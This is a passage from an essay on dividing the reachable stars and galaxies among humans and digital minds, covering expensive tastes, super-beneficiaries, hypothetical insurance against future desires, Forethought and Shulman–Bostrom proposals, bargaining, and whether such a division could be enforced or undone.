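Some claims for a larger share have nothing to do with taste. Cohen describes a man with paralysed legs who needs an expensive wheelchair. Egalitarians would supply it without asking how happy he is. They would also pay for medicine if he could move his arms perfectly well but was in severe pain afterwards. Some owners of stars could have similar claims because their minds run on hardware that wastes half its power, or because their share contains fewer usable stars than the survey indicated.

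Claims like these usually take few resources to meet. Someone whose hardware wastes half its power always needs twice as much as other people, and the reserve in the example could double the shares of 920 million such people. Claims that keep multiplying would exhaust the fund, and these come mostly from people who want growth for its own sake. Most people with the strongest arguments for extra resources therefore don't threaten the settlement.

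A mind that has already grown is a harder case. If someone with a mind a million times human size runs out of resources, cutting it back to human size would take away abilities they already have, which seems more like an injury than a disappointment. But they used their stars to build that mind, and could have stopped growing while they had enough left to maintain it. A rule requiring people to set aside enough resources for upkeep before they enlarge their minds would prevent most such cases.

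### Minds that gain more from each star

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) gives a different reason to let some claims grow. It discusses super-beneficiaries, beings that turn resources into well-being much more efficiently than humans do, and lists nine ways a digital mind might become one. For example, it might need fewer resources to live, feel more intense pleasure, or run faster. Shulman and Bostrom expect the gain from speed to be close to proportional to its cost until the speed approaches the limits of technology. If resources should go where they do the most good, such minds have a strong claim to more than an equal share.

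Someone who owns stars and runs their mind faster only uses up the same energy sooner. Speed therefore strengthens their claim to a higher income per calendar year, but not to a larger stock of energy.

The general argument from efficiency also doesn't favour the people who would outgrow their shares. Growing shares would direct resources to people with expensive tastes, who get less satisfaction from each star than other people do. The efficiency argument would direct them to super-beneficiaries, who get more, and would favour newly made minds designed for the purpose over any enhanced human. Taken to its conclusion, it would leave humans with no share. Shulman and Bostrom accept that a simple utilitarian would conclude this, though they don't recommend it.

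*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* also considers claims that grow because the number of claimants grows. If digital minds can copy themselves and each has a right to a basic income, the population could multiply until the income fell below what a human needs to survive. The paper calls claims to transfer payments under such conditions "effectively insatiable". *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that this blurs the difference between a single being with a stronger claim than any human and many ordinary beings whose claims add up. The objection is fair, and the two cases call for different rules. A settlement can limit what any one mind receives, but to limit the number of minds, it has to control how people make them.

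Shulman and Bostrom argue that if humans could produce a baby every few minutes from garden debris, governments would restrict reproduction, perhaps with quotas or by making parents post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs. They also suggest that people who copied themselves might have to share one vote with their copies. With fixed shares, the equivalent rule is that every new mind gets its stars from whoever makes it. A founder with 480 million stars could then have 480 million descendants with a star each, and the fund would owe nothing more.

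### Insuring against one's own future desires

Dworkin's idea of hypothetical insurance could be a middle course between fixed shares and shares that grow with desire. According to Pomona College's *Dworkin Notes for September 24*, he imagines people who know their ambitions and what these cost, but don't know whether they have handicaps or whether anyone will want their skills. They can buy insurance against both, and the cover they would choose shows how much help society owes to those who turn out to be unlucky.

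Dworkin's hypothetical insurance market is meant to cover blindness but not expensive tastes. Part of the reason must be that people who know their ambitions face no uncertainty about what they will want. But for someone about to enlarge their mind, future ambitions are as unpredictable as blindness is to a sighted person. The market therefore seems to allow insurance against those ambitions, even though Dworkin himself opposed paying for expensive tastes.

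Suppose everyone puts one percent of their share into an insurance pool, for a total of 4 × 10^16 stars. If one person in a million later develops a desire that the policy covers, each of them gets about 4.8 trillion stars, 10,000 times an ordinary share. For someone who wants twice as many resources each century, that covers about 1,300 more years of growth.

Whether a person should buy this insurance depends on how their satisfaction grows with resources. Someone whose satisfaction always follows the logarithm of resources should refuse, because the certain loss of one percent lowers their satisfaction about a thousand times more than a one-in-a-million chance of having 10,000 times as much raises it. Someone with a bounded desire, who would be half satisfied with one star, has little use for a large share now, so they should accept almost any policy of this kind in case their desires change.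 Losing one percent of 480 million stars takes away only about 2 × 10^-11 of a fully satisfied life. Even with a one-in-a-million chance of needing the payout, they benefit on average if it would then add more than 0.002% of such a life.

Some people would develop an insured desire in order to collect. Insurers could cap payouts, refuse to cover desires that people edited into themselves, or ask claimants to pay part of the cost. The cap is the safest of these rules because it doesn't depend on telling accidental desires from chosen ones, which may be hard in a mind that edits itself constantly. Compulsory insurance with a capped payout is the same as a fixed share with a limited reserve.

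### What writers on dividing the cosmos propose

Recent proposals divide space between value systems, and only indirectly between individual people. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the long-term effects of advanced AI, describes a world where most people have common-sense values and a minority are total utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible. If the majority turned the Milky Way into its own kind of utopia and the utilitarians had all the other reachable galaxies, each side would get nearly everything it wants.

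*Stratified Utopia* extends this to many layers. It divides space into shells around the Earth and gives the nearest ones to "mundane" values, such as friendship, raising children and being admired. The innermost shell is today's world without its atrocities. The next shells hold people who live for centuries, then people with mechanical bodies or in virtual worlds. The distant galaxies go to "exotic" values, which depend on total quantities rather than distance. The paper suggests giving 1% to mundane values and 99% to exotic ones, and puts the chance of any such outcome at about 5%. Shulman and Bostrom suggest giving 0.01% to humans and the rest to digital super-beneficiaries.

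The table shows what each would give a living person if humans divided their part equally. The third column shows when a person who starts with one star and doubles their use every century would use up the share. The last two columns compare the share with what the person would get if humans divided all the reachable stars, first for a logarithmic desire (counting today's average life as zero) and then for a desire proportional to resources.

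| Part for humans | Stars each | Years of doubling | Value, logarithmic | Value, proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (*Stratified Utopia*) | 480 million | 2,880 | 94% | 1% |
| 0.01% (Shulman and Bostrom) | 4.8 million | 2,200 | 88% | 0.01% |
| The Milky Way (Forethought) | 30 | 490 | 73% | 0.00000006% |

Shulman and Bostrom guess that, from an ordinary human point of view, having 0.01% of all resources might be at least 90% as good as having everything. That is nearly right even for someone who always wants more, provided the value they get from resources grows logarithmically. All three proposals fail badly for people who get value in proportion to the resources they have.

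### If the desires stop being satiable

Forethought doesn't assume that selfish desires can be fully satisfied. Some people might think 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, or want as many blissful copies of themselves as possible. Others might collect galaxies as some people now collect coins, or want more galaxy-sized art installations than a rival has. The essay also cites billionaires' giving today. They hold about $16 trillion, which would earn about $800 billion a year at 5%, and they give away about $50 billion. If selfish desires were quickly satisfied and the surplus went to good causes, we might expect them to give more than 6% of that income. This is weak evidence, though, because much of the rest is reinvested, and people often keep wealth they have no plans to spend.

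Trade between common-sense people and utilitarians works because they want different things. If both want as many stars as possible, every star one side gets is lost to the other, so Forethought expects little gain from bargaining between them. They could gain more if one use of stars nearly satisfied both sides, but that is unlikely if each wants something very specific.

*Stratified Utopia* offers several reasons why mundane values might stay modest. People might lock them in early to avoid competing later for resources they don't yet care about. Some desires concern particular places, such as Jerusalem or the Ganges, which distant galaxies could not replace. Rivals for status may want scarce things near Earth more than they want stars. The least convincing suggestion is that both kinds of values might grow at the same rate, so that the difference between them would persist. If people with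 mundane values come to want the distant galaxies, it doesn't help that people with exotic values want them even more.

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* offers an answer for people with proportional desires. It describes a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with copies of themselves, or with something that all of them value a little, such as flourishing civilisations. Each person values a galaxy of their own copies a thousand times as much as a galaxy of the shared thing, so if they decide separately, everyone makes copies. If they all agree to make the shared thing instead, each person gets a million galaxies of something they value a thousandth as much, which is a thousand times better than making copies.

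With 8.3 billion owners, such a bargain would be worth making even for people who valued their own copies a billion times as much as the shared good. So owners whose selfish desires had become unlimited might still agree to spend most of their stars on the shared good. But each would prefer that the others contribute, and Forethought points out that someone could escape the bargain by editing themselves to stop valuing the shared good. Its favoured remedy for now is a government that taxes everyone, which conflicts with the idea that a share belongs to its owner permanently.

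The article also predicts that once everyone is very rich, people with satiable desires would take fewer risks and would probably trade most of their resources to people whose desires are proportional. In the fund example, this is the outcome the third design is meant to produce. The sellers would be content unless their desires changed later, in which case they would have nothing left to grow with. A settlement could allow sales but bar people from selling their last few stars, which would leave the buyers with almost as much.

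### Reopening the agreement

People with modest desires are easier to bargain with before they are rich. Forethought makes this point in *Convergence and Compromise*, and a small example shows why. Suppose Ann values a comfortable life, which takes a negligible number of stars, at 1. She values further stars in proportion to their number, and all of them would be worth another 0.1. Ben values every star equally, and all of them would be worth 1 to him. Under the Nash bargaining rule, they choose the division that maximizes the product of their gains over having no deal.

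If neither gets anything without a deal, and Ann receives a fraction *x* of the stars beyond her comfortable life, the product of their gains is (1 + 0.1*x*)(1 − *x*). This is largest when *x* is zero, so Ann gets her comfortable life and Ben gets the rest. Now suppose they bargain when Ann is already sure of a comfortable life. Her gain is then 0.1*x*, and the product, 0.1*x*(1 − *x*), is largest when *x* is one half. Ann has the same desires in both cases, but she gets half the stars in the second because she no longer needs a deal to live comfortably.

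This explains why people who want the other 99% would insist on a settlement that can't be reopened, and why the humans who benefit from it might one day regret it. It also means that a small fixed share looks like a bargain partly because people are asked while they are still poor. It is debatable whether this is exploitation, since Ann gets everything she strongly cares about and would have had nothing without a deal.

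If the settlement is closed, owners can still change it by consent, through trade, but wanting more doesn't entitle them to more. If they instead expect a generous review in 10,000 years, those who spend their shares fastest will have the greatest need by then, and the review will give them resources taken from people who saved. A review could avoid this by considering only what owners started with and what went wrong through no fault of their own.

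Owners might also use threats to try to reopen the agreement. Forethought gives the example of a person who doesn't care about animals and threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless someone who does care hands over resources. An owner with 480 million stars could make terrible threats of this kind. A trustee who gives in to threats would invite more of them, which is another reason to limit any reserve to categories of claim that the settlement lists in advance.

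Shulman and Bostrom think the main difficulty is keeping a compromise in place once one side has become far more numerous and capable. A practical answer is to make sure that most of the new minds want to uphold it. That raises a moral question, since these minds would support the human share only because their makers built them to. Shulman and Bostrom compare this with editing a child's genes to produce loyalty, and suggest judging any arrangement by whether we would accept it if the minds involved were human. By that test, protecting a tiny share for the original inhabitants looks acceptable, since many societies already support minorities at some expense. Forbidding enhanced humans ever to ask for help would probably fail.

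### Whether a division of galaxies could be undone

An agreement to divide resources lasts only as long as it is enforced. *Stratified Utopia* suggests that enforcement might last because a galaxy might be much easier to defend than to capture, and because an AI that controls the resources might be able to commit itself to a division. It also notes that defence might instead be harder than attack, and that a contract made today may not bind whoever holds the stars in a billion years. Forethought expects that superintelligent AI could make contracts impossible to break, which would protect the human share from more powerful neighbours but also prevent anyone from correcting a mistake in the terms.

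*Stratified Utopia* also explains that dividing the cosmos by place is better than dividing it by time, because nobody has to leave. If mundane values had the whole cosmos for a million years and exotic values then took over, the inhabitants would have to leave.

Distance makes some of the division irreversible, whatever the contract says. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is about 2.5 million light-years away, so a message there and its reply would take about five million years. Nothing can return from the most distant galaxies people could settle, so if settlers there took more than their share, the rest of humanity could never recover it. Any rules for those galaxies would have to be sent with the first ships.

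The ships could carry instructions to occupy a galaxy and leave it unused until a ruling arrives. This works only if the ruling is sent while a signal from Earth can still reach the galaxy. The distance that ships and signals can reach, now some 13 billion light-years for the fastest probes, shrinks by roughly one light-year each year. The reachable volume therefore shrinks by about three parts in 13 billion a year, or roughly one of the 4 billion reachable galaxies.

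Leaving the distant part of a reserve unassigned for 1,000 years would therefore lose only about 1,000 in every 4 billion galaxies, and even a million years would lose only about 0.02%. People could spend far longer than all of recorded history finding out what enhanced minds want before deciding who gets those stars. After a billion years about a fifth of the galaxies would be out of reach, and after ten billion most of them would be. Someone whose desires first outgrew their share that late could still draw on a reserve in the Milky Way and the few dozen galaxies bound to it by gravity, as long as the trustee had kept some there.
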